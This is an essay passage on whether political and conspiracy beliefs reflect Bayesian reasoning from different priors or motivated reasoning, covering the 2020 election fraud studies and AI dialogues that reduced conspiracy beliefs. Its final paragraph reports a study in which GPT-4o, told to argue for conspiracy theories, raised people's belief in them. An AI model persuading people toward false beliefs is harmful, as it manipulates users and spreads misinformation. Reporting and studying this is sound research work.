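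In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Dorst identifies a limit to this defence. On standard Bayesian assumptions, no one can rationally *expect* to become surer of her view, whatever her background beliefs. Before the panel reports, the believer in the example should think that it has a 76% chance of denying telepathy, which would raise her confidence to 86%, and a 24% chance of not denying it, which would lower her confidence to 61%. Weighted by those chances, the average is the 80% she began with. If she can predict that every report will strengthen her belief, she either isn't a standard Bayesian or is wrong about the evidence, whatever her background beliefs. Dorst thinks that predictable polarization can still be rational, but only if we drop some of the standard assumptions.

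So the networks show that good reasoners can polarize. To show that this explains a particular dispute, researchers would have to measure people's background beliefs first. *Rational Irrationality* fitted networks to the answers people gave about climate change after receiving information about the scientific consensus. Because researchers adjust such a network to match the answers, a good fit shows which background beliefs could explain those answers, but not that people held the beliefs for good reasons.

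### The 2020 election

Psychologists Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, Matt Jones and Tor Wager studied this problem in *A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election* (2023). They surveyed 1,642 Americans on 4 November 2020, while officials in six key states were still counting votes. According to Dartmouth's *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems* (2023), people said which candidate they preferred and how strongly, who they thought would win the true vote, and how likely fraud was to affect the result. The researchers then showed each person a randomly chosen map on which either Joe Biden or Donald Trump had won the remaining states, and asked about fraud again.

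Supporters of both candidates believed more in fraud when the map showed their candidate losing and less when it showed him winning. The stronger their preference, the larger the change. The researchers built a Bayesian model that accurately predicted these changes, which look like wishful thinking, without using information about whom anyone wanted to win. The model included three prior beliefs, about how common fraud was, who would win the true vote, and which side fraud would help. It predicted the changes better than models in which people believe what they want to believe or models that left out some of the three beliefs.

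In a simplified version, nobody cheats for Trump, and news that Biden has won means either that he won the true vote or that Trump did and fraud reversed the result.

| Prior that Trump wins the true vote | Prior that fraud would reverse a Trump win | Belief that fraud decided it, after a Biden win |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 47% |
| 95% | 50% | 90% |

The middle two people start with the same suspicion of fraud and see the same map, but one ends up five times as convinced as the other because they differed in how sure they were that Trump had more voters. About a third of the sample resembled the person in the last row, blaming a hypothetical loss almost entirely on fraud. Botvinik-Nezer told Dartmouth that evidence against fraud may therefore fail to persuade people until they also accept that most voters preferred the other candidate.

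This study separates priors from updating better than most because it measured the priors beforehand and assigned the news at random. Its weakness is that the news was hypothetical. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes an experiment by Lilley and Wheaton in which people changed their beliefs less when they received information as fact than as a hypothesis, especially if it was unwelcome. People may therefore reason more calmly about hypothetical news than about a real defeat.

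Belief in the claim also persisted after the votes were counted. Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Examining false beliefs about voter fraud*, surveyed voters three days after news organisations declared Biden the winner. Most Trump voters in their sample believed that fraud was widespread and that Trump had won. The belief was more common among those who knew more about politics and followed the news more closely. Nussbaum (2026), in *Why Do So Many People Believe the 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Was Stolen?*, reports that about a third of Americans still thought in 2024 that the election had been stolen, and finds no credible evidence that it was.

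*Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* argues that these people were acting rationally on heavily skewed priors when they did not change their minds as courts threw out one lawsuit after another. But a strong prior is not enough to explain this. Suppose someone is 90% sure of fraud and thinks a court is half as likely to dismiss a suit if the fraud is real. Ten independent dismissals should bring her below 1%. To stay near 90%, she must think courts would dismiss the suits almost as readily either way, perhaps because the judges are part of the plot. Researchers could ask separately what people believe about the courts.

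Nussbaum emphasizes this kind of trust. Many of Trump's supporters thought him competent and on their side, so they took his word as evidence and distrusted the journalists and officials who contradicted him. Nussbaum also describes surveillance footage from Georgia that seemed to show election workers pulling ballots out of suitcases, which Trump's lawyers called a "smoking gun". The containers held ballots that workers had stored securely for the night. The footage would look the same after an ordinary day's count, so its likelihood ratio is about 1, and it seems damning only to viewers who have not heard this explanation.

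### Wishes that look like priors

The rival explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people process information in a way that leads them to the conclusion they want. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies political disagreement, says that, in Bayesian terms, a person's political identity influences the likelihood ratio she gives to new evidence. Its researchers point out that keeping an opinion after reading contrary evidence does not in itself show motivated reasoning, because a Bayesian with a firm prior would hardly change her opinion either.

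A good fit to Bayes' rule does not rule out motivated reasoning. Andrew Little proves this in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, and the simplest case needs only one extra term:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds × wish

If a voter's wish that a claim be true always triples the odds she gives it, and her prior odds without that wish would be 1 to 9, she will respond to any news exactly as an unbiased person with prior odds of 1 to 3 would. Little shows that for every motivated reasoner of the kind he models, there is a Bayesian with different priors who responds identically. Differences in how Democrats and Republicans react to news therefore cannot establish motivated reasoning, and it could still be present even if a Bayesian model explains them.

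In the election study, the belief that one's own candidate would win the true vote went into the model as a prior. Even if that belief was partly a wish, the model would still have predicted the updating well. The study therefore gives good evidence that wishes did not add much when people saw the map, but little evidence about how wishes had shaped what they believed that morning. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* draws a similar conclusion about disputes over global warming. Its results are equally consistent with people wanting to reach a particular conclusion and with people wanting the truth but disagreeing about which sources are credible.

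Some experiments can tell faulty updating from different priors because they use evidence that has a known effect on any Bayesian. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) asked people questions with numerical answers on subjects such as crime, immigration and climate change. Each person gave a median guess, one that she thought the true figure was equally likely to be above or below. A source then told her that the figure was higher or lower than her guess, and she judged whether the source was reliable.

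A person who reports her median estimate of a figure thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. A reliable source says "higher" if the true figure is higher, and a source that always gives the wrong direction says "higher" if it is lower. By her own estimate, each source therefore has a 50% chance of saying "higher". The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message should leave her trust in the source unchanged, whatever her politics and however strong her prior. But people trusted the message more when it pointed in the direction that suited their politics. Different priors cannot explain this, provided that people reported their medians correctly, because the design cancels them out.

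*Of preferences and priors* reports four studies with 4,010 people that compare the effects of preferences and priors. Some participants rated the quality of a piece of political research before learning its result, and others rated it afterwards. Among those who knew the result, prior beliefs and preferences each affected the ratings independently. The effect of priors is not clearly a fault, since a surprising result is a reason to suspect the method behind it, just as a surprising claim is a reason to trust a speaker less. Preferring a particular result is never a reason to judge the method differently, so the separate effect of preferences is better evidence of motivated reasoning. That evidence depends on measuring priors well, because with a crude measure some of their effect would be mistaken for an effect of preferences.

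Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence should not affect the final belief, and Little and Nunnari tested this without measuring anyone's priors. In one experiment, people read about real American ballot measures, saw which party's politicians supported each one, and read reasons for or against it. If party loyalty distorts how people read the reasons, an endorsement should matter more when it comes first. Endorsements had more than twice the effect of a favourable reason, but it made no difference whether they came before or after the reasons. In another experiment, people were assigned to argue for or against a measure. Support for the measure was about 7% higher among its assigned defenders than among its assigned opponents when people learned their side after reading the information, and nearly 12% higher when they learned it beforehand.

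Little and Nunnari suspect that arguing distorts judgment more than party loyalty does. Someone who argues to a mocking friend that a house is haunted may therefore talk herself into more certainty than the noises justified. But Little and Nunnari's method detects only motives that the experiment triggers, so it would miss a Trump voter's existing hope that Trump had won.

*Bayesian or biased?* measured how far people's political beliefs ended up from an unbiased Bayesian benchmark, and found that those who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to it. This contradicts some psychologists' proposal that motivated reasoning is mainly a habit of clever people.

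### Arguing with a machine about a conspiracy theory

If people believe conspiracy theories because the theories meet a psychological need, contrary facts should do little to change their minds, but if their beliefs come from what they have read and whom they trust, good evidence should persuade them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this with 2,190 believers. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, which responded to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect was still there two months later. Participants' belief in other conspiracy theories they had not discussed also weakened.

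According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker who examined claims made by the model rated 99.2% of them true, 0.8% misleading and none false. Costello and colleagues have since posted what they call a correction archive of the study's data. Its description still gives the fall as about 20%.

The result counts against the idea that these beliefs are immune to evidence, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people updated correctly. Someone who began at 80% and fell by a fifth, to 64%, updated as if the whole conversation had a likelihood ratio of 2.25 against the theory. That seems small for several accurate replies to her own best arguments, but nobody knows the right figure. A believer who suspects that the facts come from the people behind the plot should move less than one who trusts the source. The experiment measured people's priors and then gave them new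 evidence, but it did not independently measure how strong that evidence was, so it cannot distinguish a stubborn update from reasonable distrust of the source.

Later experiments have narrowed down why the dialogues persuade people. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, found that short dialogues also reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, which it had expected to be harder to shift because they are tied to prejudice and to religious and ethnic identity. The ADL attributes the original effect mainly to the facts in the model's replies. In a 2025 study by Esther Boissin and colleagues, telling people that they were talking to a human expert instead of an AI made little difference.

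In work posted in 2026, Costello and other researchers had a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o, discuss conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The model raised belief when told to argue for a theory about as much as it lowered belief when told to argue against it. A Bayesian who trusted the model would move towards whichever case she heard, and so would someone who gave her own prior too little weight.
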